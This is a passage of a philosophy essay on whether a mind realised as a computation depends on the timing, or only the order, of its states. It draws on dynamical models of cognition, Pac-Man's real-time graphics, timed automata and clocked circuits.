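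Whether the order-only view allows this depends on how the computer gets the states. Normally each state comes from the one before, by some rule F:

s₁ = F(s₀), s₂ = F(s₁), s₃ = F(s₂), and so on.

To work out s₃ before s₂, the computer needs a shortcut. If the rule is "add 3" and s₀ is 0, it can use the formula sₙ = 3n to produce s₅ = 15 first and s₂ = 6 afterwards. Every state is correct, but the computer gets each one directly from its number in the series, so no state leads to the next, and the mind is lost along with the causal links.

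No one knows of such a shortcut for a brain. A more realistic method would be to run the simulation once in the normal order, save its state at the start of each second, and then rerun the seconds in a random order. Suppose the copy counts one number per second, and the computer reruns second 7, then second 2, then second 9. Every state still causes the next within each second, but no second in the rerun causes another, because each starts from a state saved during the first run.

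So a defender of the order-only view should say that the first run contained someone counting to ten, while the second contained ten separate fragments. In the seventh fragment, the copy seems to remember having just said "six", because the saved state includes that memory. It would report the memory whatever the computer had run before, so its failure to notice the shuffling is no evidence that its experience survived it.

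Shuffling the seconds gives each one a different cause, the saved record, whereas the thousand-year pause delays the next state without changing its cause.

If we cut the ten seconds all the way down to single states, no transitions remain, and the order-only view implies that nothing in the second run is conscious. Somewhere in between, the fragments become too short to contain an experience, but the view does not specify where. Psychology offers a rough guide in the "specious present", the short stretch of time that we seem to take in all at once, as when we see something move. Mogensen reports that estimates of its length are typically below a second. Fragments that covered a few specious presents might well contain complete experiences.

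Commercial chatbots already work in a similar way. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, explains that one processor may handle many customers' requests almost simultaneously, and that different machines may answer successive messages in one conversation. After each answer, the server frees the memory that held its working, so the next machine has only the text of the whole conversation to work from. If the interwoven computations were conscious when run alone, Shiller thinks it would be coherent to say either that a cluster of processors contains many minds or that it contains at most one. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) suggests that to describe such systems as conscious at all, we would have to make room for "a profoundly fragmented sense of time".

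### A whole life in one turn of a crank

All these cases take time, but the philosopher Alexander Pruss argues on his blog that if the mind is a computation, a whole life might take none. He imagines a vast system of gears that does everything a deterministic brain would compute in a lifetime. The gears are perfectly rigid and mesh perfectly, so a single turn of a crank moves them all at once. Each result still explains the next, because one gear drives another, but all the results come at the same time.

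Pruss concludes that either computational theories of mind are false or someone could experience many years without any real time passing. A commenter called Brian makes the problem more specific with the example of a day of experience that begins with a sensation of red and ends with a sensation of green. He says the green surely comes after the red in any stream of experience exactly like it, but in the gears the green doesn't come after the red.

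One solution Pruss considers is that a system might have an internal time, which consists in the causal order of events inside it and is as real as the time on our clocks. The green would then come later in the machine's own time. This suits the order-only view, which could already take "order" to mean causal order. But Pruss also gives a case against identifying internal time with causal order. A conscious computer called Alice thinks about calculus for four days, and then an operator backs up its memory. On day 5 it thinks about the foundations of mathematics, which it finds unpleasant, and on day 6 about group theory. The operator then restores the backup, and on day 7 Alice thinks about foundations again. Nothing Alice computed on day 6 affects day 7, yet Pruss thinks it would be rational for Alice to dread the next day on the evening of day 6.

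A functionalist could reply that day 7 comes next on the calendar but follows day 4 in Alice's mental life. I would dread an operation tomorrow even if a drug were going to erase today from my memory, but I would still have the same brain, mostly unchanged by the drug. How far the dread makes sense for Alice depends on whether the machine's survival matters or only the continuity of its thoughts.

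The gears could not exist in our world. A push takes time to travel through any real material, so a gear always moves slightly later than the one that drives it. In our world causes come before their effects, so if a mind's states cause one another, they must occur in that order in time. Pruss's argument is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that a certain computation would be a mind under any possible laws of nature than to the claim that it would be one under ours.

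Real parallel computers could still produce smaller mismatches. Suppose someone remembers a tune and then works out 7 × 8, and neither thought depends on the other. Two processors could do the arithmetic before the tune, then combine the results so that the person remembers the tune coming first. The later thought can run early only if it contains no trace of the earlier one. If the person was still humming while multiplying, the computer would have to do the tune first.

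### Would a slow mind find the day long?

So far the question has been whether a slow mind has experiences at all. If it does, and we run it at a tenth of the normal speed, would time feel normal to it?

A mind slowed uniformly along with its surroundings will judge that time is passing normally. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* makes this point about a brain that a computer simulates, together with its environment, more slowly than real time. But Mogensen distinguishes how much time people judge to have passed from how quickly it seems to pass. People with depression, for example, often say that time drags, but their estimates of how long something lasted don't differ significantly from other people's. So the slowed mind's judgement doesn't guarantee that time feels normal to it.

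Mogensen discusses two theories of what the feeling consists in. On the first, which the philosophers Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips defend, it depends on how fast our thoughts run compared with the events we perceive. A student whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour said that the few seconds before the car stopped seemed like five minutes. On this theory, danger speeds up thought, so the world seems slow by comparison. On the second theory, experience consists of a series of frames, and an event feels longer the more frames it fills. With frames of 450 milliseconds, a ten-second event would fill about 22.

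| | Mind and surroundings both ten times slower | Only the mind ten times slower |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of thought compared with events | Unchanged, so time feels normal | A tenth of normal, so events seem to rush past |
| Frames per event | Still about 22 | About 2, so the event feels much shorter |

Both theories therefore support the order-only view when everything slows down together. Even in the right-hand column, the rush might be noticeable only to someone used to a faster pace. Mogensen doubts that time seems fast or slow to any creature perceiving the world in its usual way. People stop seeing a light flicker at about 60 flashes a second, while a pied flycatcher can still see the flicker at up to 146. Yet the bird presumably doesn't find its days slow.

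It is tempting to support this answer with relativity. An astronaut who travels at speed v ages more slowly than people on Earth, according to the formula

Δτ = Δt × √(1 − v²/c²)

where Δt is the time that passes on Earth, Δτ the time on board and c the speed of light. At 99.5 per cent of the speed of light, the astronaut ages one year while ten pass on Earth, and presumably feels quite normal. But every clock on board slows down by the same factor, along with every chemical reaction. By the ship's clock, the astronaut's neurons take exactly as long as they always did.

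The time measured by a clock travelling with the astronaut is called proper time. Mogensen takes it to be the objective duration of an experience, since all observers agree on it. By this measure, the astronaut's brain has not slowed, but a brain slowed tenfold in a laboratory does run ten times slower by the clock on the laboratory wall. Someone who thinks that experience needs electrical activity at a certain frequency can therefore consistently expect the astronaut to feel normal and the laboratory brain to feel nothing. Slowing a simulated clock along with a simulated brain doesn't make that case like the astronaut's, because a real clock in the same room as the computer still measures the slowdown.

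### Is a slower pain a longer pain?

Even if a slowed mind has the same experiences, there might be more of them in some sense. Mogensen imagines that tiny probes record everything in the nervous system of a woman, Simone. After her death, people simulate her life on computers running at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. He assumes for the sake of argument that each run produces the same experiences. Many people think it obvious that Simone's headaches are equally bad in every run.

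One argument that timing doesn't matter is that slowed, paused and scattered runs all carry out the same computation. If the mind is a computation of the kind a Turing machine performs, and a Turing machine's description includes no durations, then the time a run takes can't matter. Mogensen objects that experience unfolds in time, so a model that leaves time out should be presumed incomplete. Computational theories of mind can still be true if he is right, since their defenders often add assumptions about how long each operation takes in a brain.

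In a discussion of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter named Michael told Mogensen that the argument doesn't need computation. If two brains go through the same physical events, one of them twice as fast in every respect, he thought any plausible theory should count their pleasures and pains as equal. Mogensen answered that if the reason is again that our description of the brains leaves out time, the same objection applies. He added that he had not tried to show that the two brains differ, only that this is a bad reason for thinking they don't. When Michael asked what a timeless model fails to explain about consciousness, Mogensen said it was just the fact that experience unfolds in time.

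That answer is unlikely to persuade a functionalist, who can say that experience unfolds in time because its states come one after another, at whatever pace. But Mogensen is right that the absence of timing from a Turing machine's description doesn't show that timing is irrelevant to a mind. The view that only the order of states matters needs another argument, such as the one from a series of gradually slower brains.

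Another argument for treating the runs as equal is that Simone could never tell them apart. Mogensen replies that this depends on which moments we compare. An hour after the start, two runs at different speeds will be at different points in her life. The runs match only if we pair moments by how far through her life she is, which assumes that clock time doesn't matter.

It is also not enough that some pairing of moments exists. Mogensen imagines a mind with almost no memory that feels a constant pain for one second, and compares it with the same mind feeling the same pain for two. If we pair each moment t of the first pain with moment 2t of the second, the mind could not tell the two moments in any pair apart. Yet the second pain is surely worse, so matching moments can't settle how bad a pain is. The second pain lasts longer, but it isn't the first in slow motion, because the mind's memory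 reaches back the same few milliseconds in both. If the mind works in steps, it goes through twice as many during the second pain.

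## Do dynamical models show that thinking needs real time?

In the 1990s, cognitive scientists known as dynamicists argued that the Turing machine is the wrong model for the mind because it treats time only as an order of steps. They wanted to describe thinking with the kind of equations physicists use for planets and pendulums, in which quantities change continuously and at definite rates. If they are right, a theory based only on the order of a mind's states may leave out something essential.

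A dynamical system is a set of quantities that change together over time according to a rule. For a pendulum, the quantities are its angle and speed. If we plot angle along one axis of a graph and speed along the other, every possible state of the pendulum is a point on the graph. This graph is the pendulum's state space, and the pendulum traces a path through it as it swings. Friction eventually brings the pendulum to rest, hanging straight down. That resting state is an attractor, a state towards which nearby paths lead. The pendulum's length is a control parameter, because it affects the swinging but the swinging doesn't affect it.

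Dynamicists think of a mental state as a position in a space like this, and of thinking as movement through it. Weiskopf explains in *The Place of Time in Cognition* that a small change in a control parameter can remove an attractor altogether, making a system that had settled there suddenly move elsewhere. Port (2002), in *The Dynamical Systems Hypothesis in Cognitive Science*, traces the approach partly to neuroscience, where equations of this kind have modeled single neurons very well since the 1950s.

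### Watt's governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the case for dynamicism in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995). His main example was the governor, a device that James Watt developed in the late eighteenth century to keep a steam engine running at a steady speed when its load changed. An engineer today might do the same job with a computer that follows these steps:

1. Measure the speed of the flywheel.
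2. Compare it with the desired speed. If they match, go back to step 1.
3. Measure the steam pressure and calculate how much it needs to change.
4. Calculate how far to turn the throttle valve to produce that change.
5. Turn the valve and go back to step 1.

Watt's governor has no such steps. The engine turns an upright spindle with two hinged arms, each carrying a weight. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and upwards, and a linkage closes the throttle. As the engine slows down, the arms drop and the throttle opens. The engine's speed and the arms' angle influence each other continuously, which is an example of coupling. Van Gelder suggested that minds might be more like this device than like a Turing machine.

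Watt's governor also depends on clock time. If the spindle turns steadily at ω radians per second, arms of length l settle at an angle θ from the vertical, where

cos θ = g / (lω²)

and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second per second. Arms 30 centimetres long settle at 34° when the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at 47° when it turns 66 times a minute. Below about 55 turns a minute, they don't lift at all.

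If we ran the engine a thousand times slower, the governor's arms would hang straight down unless we made them 300 kilometres long, because gravity would still pull at its normal strength. If we could also make gravity a million times weaker and slow every other process to match, the governor would work just as before. That would be uniform rescaling. But Watt's governor needs a certain pace because of its design rather than its function. A functionalist who cares about its job of keeping the engine steady doesn't need to change gravity, since a step-by-step device could do that job for the slow engine.

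Eliasmith (1997), in *Computation and Dynamical Models of Mind*, asks how a mind is supposed to resemble a governor. A Turing machine is a mathematical object, proved equivalent to the other members of a well-defined class, but the governor is a single physical device, so we have no definite way to tell whether another system resembles it in the relevant respects. Eliasmith also finds nothing new in the lessons van Gelder drew, including that very different systems can perform the same task. Connectionists, who model the mind with networks of simple connected units, already accepted them.

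Much of the later argument was about whether the governor contains representations. Van Gelder said that the angle of the arms does not represent the engine's speed. William Bechtel argued in 1998 that it does, because the linkage uses the angle to adjust the valve to the speed. In the blog post *Oh crap. Re-thinking van Gelder (A purple peril)* (2015), a long-standing admirer of van Gelder's argument admits to being partly persuaded by Bechtel. A more recent analysis describes the governor as making inferences. The dispute has little bearing on timing, because the arms rise at the same rate whether or not they represent anything.

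### Two fingers and a metronome

Dynamicists have a better example in human movement. Scott Kelso asked people to wag both index fingers in time with a metronome. At low speeds, people can move both fingers inwards together and then outwards together (in phase), or move one in while the other goes out, like windscreen wipers (out of phase). If they start out of phase and the metronome speeds up, they suddenly switch to moving in phase, typically at around two cycles a second. When the metronome slows down again, they can move out of phase only at a speed somewhat below the one at which they switched.

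Hermann Haken, Kelso and Herbert Bunz modelled this with a single equation. Let φ be the relative phase, meaning how far one finger is ahead of the other in its cycle. It is 0 when the fingers are in phase and π radians, or 180°, when they are out of phase. The equation is

dφ/dt = −a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ

where a and b are positive, and the ratio b/a falls as the fingers move faster.

To find out whether a pattern is stable, we can suppose that the fingers slip slightly from it, by a small angle ε, and work out whether the slip grows or shrinks. If they slip from the in-phase pattern, φ = ε. For small angles, sin ε is roughly ε and sin 2ε is roughly 2ε, so

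dε/dt ≈ −(a + 4b)ε

The slip always shrinks, because a + 4b is positive. If they slip from the out-of-phase pattern, φ = π + ε. Now sin φ is roughly −ε, while sin 2φ is still roughly 2ε, so

dε/dt ≈ (a − 4b)ε

This slip shrinks only if 4b is greater than a, that is, if b/a is greater than 1/4. Once b/a falls to 1/4, the out-of-phase pattern is no longer an attractor, and even the smallest slip moves the fingers towards the in-phase pattern.

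A large slip can also cause a switch before the ratio gets that low. While both patterns are stable, there is an unstable phase on each side of the out-of-phase pattern, where cos φ = −a/4b. If the fingers slip past either of these phases, they end up in phase. The table gives some values for a = 1 per second.

| b/a | A small slip from the out-of-phase pattern | Slips from which the fingers recover |
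|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halves in 0.23 seconds | Up to 76° |
| 0.5 | Halves in 0.69 seconds | Up to 60° |
| 0.3 | Halves in 3.5 seconds | Up to 34° |
| 0.2 | Doubles in 3.5 seconds | None |

Kelso wanted to explain the switch without supposing that the brain contains a program that triggers it. In the equation, the change of pattern comes from the way the fingers affect each other at different speeds, not from a separate instruction.

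Doubling both a and b halves all the times in the middle column but changes nothing in the last column, and the out-of-phase pattern still becomes unstable when b/a reaches 1/4. Multiplying a and b by any other positive factor also affects only how quickly the phase changes, not which patterns are stable.

Two cycles a second is a speed in clock time, but people presumably switch at that speed because of how it compares with the speed of their nerves and muscles. If we slowed a person and the metronome uniformly by a factor of a thousand, the switch would come at two cycles every thousand seconds, or roughly one every eight minutes. Kelso's experiments therefore show that relative timing affects how people move, but not that people would need to move at any particular number of cycles per second to have the same kind of coordination.

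### Is there a new mental state at every instant?

In *It's About Time* (1995), van Gelder and the linguist Robert Port argue that equations for continuous change describe cognitive processes better than computational models do. Their reason is that computational models go through separate states one after another, but "cognitive processes always unfold in real time". Weiskopf distinguishes two claims that van Gelder and Port make about real time. The first is that a cognitive system is in some state at every instant, and normally in a different state from one instant to the next. The second is that how long things take matters to how a cognitive system works.

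Weiskopf doubts the claim about instants. In a small fraction of a second, chemicals drift slightly between nerve cells, muscle fibres contract imperceptibly and electrical impulses travel part of the way along nerve fibres. Van Gelder and Port thought that all such changes are cognitive, because cognitive processes are physical processes. But even if every mental state is a physical state, many slightly different physical states could be the same mental state. For example, my brain changes constantly while I go on believing that Paris is in France.

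Van Gelder and Port admitted that mental long division might involve separate steps, but they thought a tennis player needs states as finely graded as the movements of the ball. Weiskopf replies that the player needs only distinctions fine enough to hit the ball. Much of cognition consists of ignoring differences, and an animal that registered every one might be overwhelmed. He adds that although the sense organs respond in a graded way, nerves carry their signals over long distances as all-or-nothing pulses. Eliasmith (2001) argues similarly in *Attractive and In-Discrete* that recent findings give reason to question how important continuity is to cognition.

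The point about pulses is less convincing than the point about tennis. A pulse may be all or nothing in size, but its arrival time can still vary continuously. But Weiskopf is right that van Gelder and Port can't establish a continuum of mental states just by pointing out that the brain is physical.

Even if they could, it would not follow that thoughts need a certain pace. Suppose we change the finger equation to

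dφ/dt = s(φ) × (−a sin φ − 2b sin 2φ)

where s(φ) is a positive number that can be different for each phase. Let b/a be 0.2, so that a relative phase of 170° drifts down to 0°. If s is 1 everywhere except between 100° and 90°, where it is one millionth, the phase will take a million times longer than before to cross that range. Yet it will pass through exactly the same continuous range of values, in the same order, and approach the same attractor. The order-only view can therefore apply to a continuous system as well as to a machine with separate steps. "The right order" then means the order of the points along a path.

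This works only if everything in the system slows down together. If we slowed only one of several quantities that affect one another, the system would generally follow a different path, as with the slowed memory search. The order-only view doesn't imply that its mind would then stay the same. Dynamical equations describe well how the path depends on relative speeds, because they include the rate at which each quantity changes.

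### Does it matter how long thinking takes?

The claim that durations matter is harder to dismiss. To follow a conversation, for example, we have to work out the grammar of one sentence before too many more arrive. Weiskopf accepts that this timing matters to the listener but denies that psychologists must therefore include durations in their definition of what the listener is doing. He agrees with Pylyshyn that types of mental process have no duration of their own.

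That reply is consistent, but it leaves open which definition is right. Eliasmith points out in *Dynamics, Control, and Cognition* that many theories ignore time for practical reasons. A psychologist may leave durations out of a model because they are hard to measure, or because the model is meant to cover creatures that think at different speeds. Neither reason shows that durations make no difference to the mind.

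Weiskopf also considers a compromise in which psychologists keep their symbolic models but add an estimate of how long the brain takes to perform each basic operation. If a model needs eight operations and each takes 50 milliseconds, the process should take 400 milliseconds. Dynamicists object that psychologists can choose whatever times fit the data. Weiskopf replies that these estimates can be tested. If the same operation is supposed to occur in another task, it should take the same time there, and studies of the brain may eventually reveal how long it takes.

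The cognitive scientist Allen Newell had already used timing in this way. He pointed out that the speed of neurons limits how many operations can happen one after another during a simple action. If each operation takes at least five milliseconds and the action takes half a second, at most 100 can happen in sequence. A psychologist can therefore reject a model that needs 10,000 sequential operations, even if it gives all the right answers.

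Newell called this the "real-time constraint". It limits which models could describe a human brain, and it depends on the ratio between two durations, not on a deadline set by a person's surroundings. If we slowed the neurons and the action by the same factor, the limit would still be 100. The constraint is good evidence about how people think, but it doesn't rule out a slower creature that thinks in the same way.

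### A decision with no fixed duration

Weiskopf's most effective reply uses one of the dynamicists' own models. Decision Field Theory, by the psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, describes how people choose between options. They compare one pair of possible consequences after another, and each comparison pushes their preference toward one option or the other. They decide when the preference becomes strong enough.

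As a simplified example, suppose someone is choosing between a cheap flat and a flat near work. Thinking about the rent adds 2 to their preference for the cheap flat, and thinking about the journey to work subtracts 1. They will take the cheap flat if the total reaches 6.

| Comparison | What they think about | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rent | 2 |
| 2 | Journey | 1 |
| 3 | Rent | 3 |
| 4 | Rent | 5 |
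| 5 | Journey | 4 |
| 6 | Rent | 6 |

They choose the cheap flat after six comparisons. If we raised the threshold, they would need more comparisons, but their choice would depend less on what happened to come to mind first. A model of this kind can therefore explain why people often make better decisions when they take longer. The full theory has seven parameters and also accounts for other findings, such as that some people prefer A to B and B to C but not A to C.

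None of this determines how many seconds the decision takes. Busemeyer and Townsend therefore added a parameter, h, for the time needed to consider one pair of consequences before attention moves to the next. If h is 0.2 seconds, our flat-hunter decides in 1.2 seconds. If h is 2 seconds, the decision takes 12 seconds but comes out the same. They chose the value of h that best fitted their data, which is what dynamicists accuse symbolic theorists of doing. Weiskopf concludes that the method is reasonable in both cases.

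He has shown that a dynamical model can have the same gap as a symbolic one, but not that all dynamical models do. The result is still awkward for van Gelder, who treated Decision Field Theory as a leading example of dynamicism about high-level thought.

Van Gelder also relied on a related model by Busemeyer and Townsend, the motivational oscillatory theory. Eliasmith points out that it describes the decision to eat when hungry, which takes little reasoning. He adds that Busemeyer and Townsend describe their work in terms of computations carried out by a neural system. So the model doesn't support van Gelder's claim that cognition is dynamical instead of computational.

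### Real time and "ersatz" time

Van Gelder called the time of a Turing machine "ersatz", or imitation, time. He said we could label its steps with names from the New York City telephone directory instead of numbers, as long as we had enough names and kept them in order.

Critics could reply that many dynamical models also move in separate steps, especially when they run on computers. The lecture slides *The Dynamical Approach to Cognitive Science* outline van Gelder's answer that time in these models is "quasi-real", meaning that it comes in steps but the length of a step matters.

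The memory trace from the earlier example of recall loses strength at 10 per cent per second. If we calculate its strength once a second, we subtract about 10 per cent each time. If we calculate it every half-second, we have to subtract about 5 per cent, or the memory will fade too quickly. The calculation therefore has to include the length of the step, but a Turing machine's table never does.

This is a real difference, but a computer can still take a minute or a year to calculate one second of the memory's decay, because the times in the model are only quantities in the calculation. This would not have troubled van Gelder, who thought that a simulation only describes a dynamical system. When a computer calculates the path of a falling stone, nothing in the computer falls. A functionalist who thinks that a detailed simulation of a mind would itself be a mind has to reject the comparison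 with the stone, but quasi-real time gives no independent reason to accept it.

In *What is the dynamical hypothesis?*, Chater and Hahn (1998) argue that van Gelder's definition doesn't distinguish dynamical systems from Turing machines. He calls a system dynamical if its behaviour depends on distances between its states or between moments in time. They define the distance between two states of a Turing machine as the smallest number of steps that leads from one to the other, and by that measure the machine's behaviour depends on distance too.

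Van Gelder replied that we can know these distances only after we know how the machine behaves, so they can't explain its behaviour. By contrast, we can measure the angle between two positions of a governor's arms without knowing how the governor works. He therefore amended his definition to require distances we can specify independently of what the system does. This deals with their example and suggests that the important difference between the two kinds of system is the role of measurable quantities, whether or not those quantities change continuously.

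### A rival to functionalism?

Dynamicism would be a rival to functionalism if it implied that only things with certain rates of change could have minds. But Van Gelder's hypothesis was only about people and other animals, and it took no position on whether a digital computer could think. He wanted to explain how cognitive creatures work, not what makes something cognitive. He compared the hypothesis to the discovery that living things on Earth consist of cells, which doesn't tell us what it is to be alive. Even if every human thought obeyed a dynamical equation, that wouldn't show that every possible thought must.

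Dynamical models also fit functionalism quite well, because a set of equations can specify a functional organisation in detail. For example, the Haken–Kelso–Bunz equation covers what would happen at phases that a particular pair of fingers never reaches, as the counterfactual condition requires. Researchers have applied versions of it to two people coordinating their movements, so the same pattern can occur in very different physical systems. *Homeostasis Control and Causal Models* gives a causal model of Watt's governor itself, using a method developed by Iwasaki and Herbert Simon. A functionalist could use such a model to specify the governor's organisation, including its rates.

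Van Gelder accepted that dynamicists usually describe high-level patterns without relying on the details of the brain. He was arguing against the view that people are digital computers, which many functionalists also reject. *Dynamical models and van Gelder's dynamicism* (Eliasmith, 1998) also separates the models from van Gelder's philosophical position, so one can accept that the models are important without accepting everything he concluded from them.

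Functionalists who use dynamical equations still face Putnam's objection about the rock. Some of van Gelder's critics pointed out that the same relabelling could make any physical object count as realising any dynamical system. Van Gelder replied that this was a general problem for philosophers and made no difference to scientists, who can tell a reasonable description of the planets from a perverse one. His reply doesn't help someone who wants to know which systems have minds, so a dynamical functionalist still needs an account of implementation.

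Weiskopf thinks the real disagreement is about how widely psychological theories should apply. If mental processes were defined by their exact timing, very few creatures would share any. Even adults and young children might need different theories, because nerve fibres in the front of the brain keep gaining insulation until adolescence, which speeds up some processing. Psychologists could end up writing equations that described one person's movements perfectly and applied to nobody else. Weiskopf calls this little better than "mathematical biography".

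His warning applies to a theory that includes every duration, but not to one that includes only a few ratios. The rule that out-of-phase movement breaks down when b/a reaches 1/4 is precise, but also general, since two people may switch at different speeds and still follow it. Psychologists also have to decide what to treat as changing in a model and what to hold fixed. *Static-Dynamic Hybridity in Dynamical Models of Cognition* argues that dynamical models depend on choices about how to represent a system. In the finger equation, for example, we hold a and b fixed while we calculate how the phase changes, even though they would change if the fingers sped up.

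The philosopher Andy Clark suggested a middle position in 1998, that some of the brain's symbols may themselves be patterns in time. If a neural rhythm of one frequency stands for one thing and a rhythm of another frequency for something else, a psychologist can't identify the symbols without mentioning timing, but the brain may still be carrying out computations on them. Weiskopf thinks symbolic theorists should take the idea seriously, but he doubts it would satisfy dynamicists, because timing would then matter only to how the brain carries out its computations.

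If Clark is right, a brain like ours needs relative timing, because the neurons that receive a rhythm have to distinguish it from others. But if we slowed all the rhythms and neurons together, the neurons could still tell the symbols apart. A different creature might use voltages or chemicals for the same symbols and not need rhythms. Computational functionalists can therefore accept Clark's position without changing their view of what a mind is, unless they agree with Ritchie and Klein that timing is part of some computations.

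## Can timing be part of what a computation is?

Defenders and critics of computational functionalism mostly agree that a computation is an ordered series of steps, and that how long the steps take is a fact about the hardware. Ritchie and Klein disagree, because they think that for many ordinary computers, an otherwise correct answer is wrong if it comes at the wrong time. Their main example is a video game.

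### Racing a television beam

When programmers adapted the arcade game Pac-Man for the Atari 2600, a home console, they had no dedicated video memory in which to store a whole picture before sending it to the television. The program had to supply each line of the background while the television's electron beam was drawing it. The television drew a line every 63.6 microseconds, enough time for only about 76 of the processor's clock cycles.

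The graphics chip made this harder because its designers had expected symmetrical backgrounds. It holds the pattern for half a line and uses it for both halves. But the dots disappear unevenly as Pac-Man eats them, so the two halves have to differ. So the program loads the left-hand pattern before the beam starts the line, then replaces it with the right-hand pattern just before the beam reaches the middle. If it makes the change too early or too late, part of one half's pattern appears in the other half. A faster processor would not help unless the program also waited for the right moment.

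The timing also explains features of Pac-Man that the rules and the order of the program's steps do not. For example, the dots in the home version are short bars because the program had no time to draw round ones.

Engineers call this real-time computing, and they distinguish three kinds of deadline:

- If a system misses a **hard** deadline, the whole system has failed.
- A system can sometimes miss a **firm** deadline, but a late result is useless.
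- A result that misses a **soft** deadline is still useful, but less so the later it comes.

An airbag has a hard deadline, a video call frame a firm one, and a web page a soft one. Ritchie and Klein say that the Atari's deadlines are hard because regularly missing them ruins the game, though missing one line would spoil the picture only for an instant. They also point out that real-time computing is everywhere. Internet routers, for example, have to synchronise their steps with those of other computers.

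### Is a late answer a wrong answer?

Ritchie and Klein argue that the deadline for drawing the dots is part of the task, while the processor's speed is an implementation detail. They are responding to the objection that timing is only an implementation detail, because the program computes which dots to draw and the hardware determines whether it does so in time. They appeal to the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that to understand a computation we have to know why a system performs it as well as what it computes. A cash register adds because shops need totals. A jet's autoland system may add the same numbers, but it does so to land the plane, and a sum that arrives after touchdown can't help it do that.

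Pylyshyn and Weiskopf had a different worry, that if timing counts as part of a computation because engineers care about it, then cost, size and beauty should count too. Ritchie and Klein answer that an adding machine can be ugly and expensive and still add correctly, whereas an autoland system that misses its deadlines does not work correctly. Some computers do have to fit inside other machines, but Ritchie and Klein suspect that size matters only because it helps the computer meet its deadlines.

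I find this answer only partly convincing. A pacemaker too large to implant has failed as a pacemaker, but we would not say that its chip computed anything wrongly. A critic can likewise say that the late autoland system failed at landing despite correct arithmetic. Ritchie and Klein need the deadline to be part of the computing task, not just the larger job, and the critic can reject that description. But the critic then has to exclude much of what programmers do, including most of the work on Pac-Man, from the theory of computation.

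A subtler objection is that the deadline can be part of the answer. The system then computes the pair (A, T) rather than A alone, where T is the time at which A is due, and this is still a timeless mathematical problem. Ritchie and Klein reply that knowing an answer is due at T does not explain how a system reliably delivers it at T. This seems right, since a program can print "change the pattern at 31 microseconds" without changing the pattern.

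Defenders of the order-only view can give a better reply, which is that the Atari's program has to meet a requirement on the order of events in the console and the television together. It has to change the pattern after the beam has drawn the left half of the line and before it draws the right half. If we slowed the console, the television and the player by the same factor, the game would be the same. Pac-Man therefore shows that a computer has to keep pace with whatever it is connected to, but not that any particular number of microseconds matters.

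### A drinks machine with a clock

Computer scientists have a standard way of writing durations into a machine table. Alur and Dill (1994), in *A theory of timed automata*, add three things to a finite-state automaton:

- **Clocks**, which all run at the same rate.
- **Resets**, which set a clock back to zero when the automaton makes a certain transition.
- **Guards**, which are conditions on the clocks, such as x < 60. The automaton can make a transition only if its guard is true.

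Alur and Dill's automata only accept or reject series of timed events, but we can give them outputs as well. Suppose the owner of Block's drinks machine wants a customer's five cents of credit to lapse after a minute. The machine needs one clock, x, which counts seconds. For nickels, its table is:

| State | Guard | Output | Next state | Reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | None | None | S2 | Set x to 0 |
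| S2 | x < 60 | Coke | S1 | None |
| S2 | x ≥ 60 | None | S2 | Set x to 0 |

If the second nickel comes too late, the machine keeps the first one and treats the second as a new start. Now suppose that two customers use identical machines, each putting in three nickels:

| | Prompt customer | Slow customer |
|---|---|---|
| First nickel | At 0 seconds: no drink, go to S2 | At 0 seconds: no drink, go to S2 |
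| Second nickel | At 40 seconds: Coke, go to S1 | At 75 seconds: no drink, stay in S2 |
| Third nickel | At 90 seconds: no drink, go to S2 | At 90 seconds: Coke, go to S1 |

The machines receive the same inputs in the same order but end up in different states, because one coin came late.

We can turn the timed machine back into an ordinary automaton by treating the passage of time as an input. Alur and Dill describe a method that inserts an event, called a tick, at regular intervals. With one tick a second, the prompt customer's second nickel comes after 40 ticks and the slow customer's after 75. These are different input sequences, so an ordinary automaton with about sixty extra states can tell them apart. The method is approximate because it doesn't record exactly when events happen between ticks.

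It lets a defender of the order-only view say that order is still all that matters. But the ticks have to come at the right rate for the customers so, as with Pac-Man, the timing that matters is between the machine and the world. If the ticks came half as often, the machine would follow its table perfectly and still sell the slow customer a Coke at 75 seconds, after only 37 ticks.

Alur and Dill also prove that if we multiply the times of all the inputs and all the numbers in the guards by the same factor, the automaton goes through the same states in the same order. With a factor of 1,000, the credit lapses after 60,000 seconds, the prompt customer's coins arrive at 0, 40,000 and 90,000 seconds, and nothing else changes. But if we slow only the machine, the slow customer gets a Coke at 75 seconds. A functionalist could therefore define minds by timed automata and still hold that a mind slowed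 along with its world is the same mind, as long as they count automata as the same when their guards differ only by a common factor.

Even if timing is part of a computation, it doesn't follow that a pause changes the computation. Alur and Dill's clocks all measure a single global time, so if we stopped the drinks machine for a thousand years after the first nickel, the credit would lapse. Lee, in *Models of Time for a Computational World*, also wants time to be part of what a program means and not just a measure of its performance. But he describes software in which part of a system can go into "suspended animation", where its own logical time stops. A drinks machine stopped in this way ten seconds after the first nickel would still have fifty seconds of credit when it started again.

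Lee's model of time also allows something like Pruss's gears, which all turn at once although each drives the next. Lee gives every event two numbers, a time and a place in a series, so an effect can happen at the same time as its cause and still come later in the series.

### When delays do no harm

Many computers can wait as long as we like between steps. Most computer chips are synchronous, meaning that a single clock controls the whole circuit. Matherat and Jaekel explain in *Concurrent computing machines and physical space-time* that all the memory elements in such a circuit change together when the clock sends a pulse. Between pulses, signals travel through the circuit and settle. The interval has to be long enough for the slowest signal to settle, but otherwise it can be any length. If settling takes 0.8 nanoseconds, the pulses can come every nanosecond, every hour or at random intervals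 longer than 0.8 nanoseconds. The circuit will make the same transitions in each case, so time in the computation is just a count of pulses.

The memory also has to last through the long pauses between ticks. Some circuits hold their contents permanently, but others lose them unless something keeps refreshing them. Apart from this, Shiller's computer that ticks once every thousand years is an ordinary computer with a very slow clock.

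Delays are more dangerous in a network whose parts work in parallel without a common clock. An OR gate's output is on whenever at least one of its inputs is on. In *A Glitch in the Theory of Delay-Insensitive Circuits*, Kuszmaul asks whether the output flickers if input a is on and input b is off, then b comes on, and shortly afterwards a goes off.

In principle it should not, because at least one input is on throughout. But suppose the signals travel to the gate along wires. At the far ends of the wires, b comes on at 0 nanoseconds and a goes off at 2.

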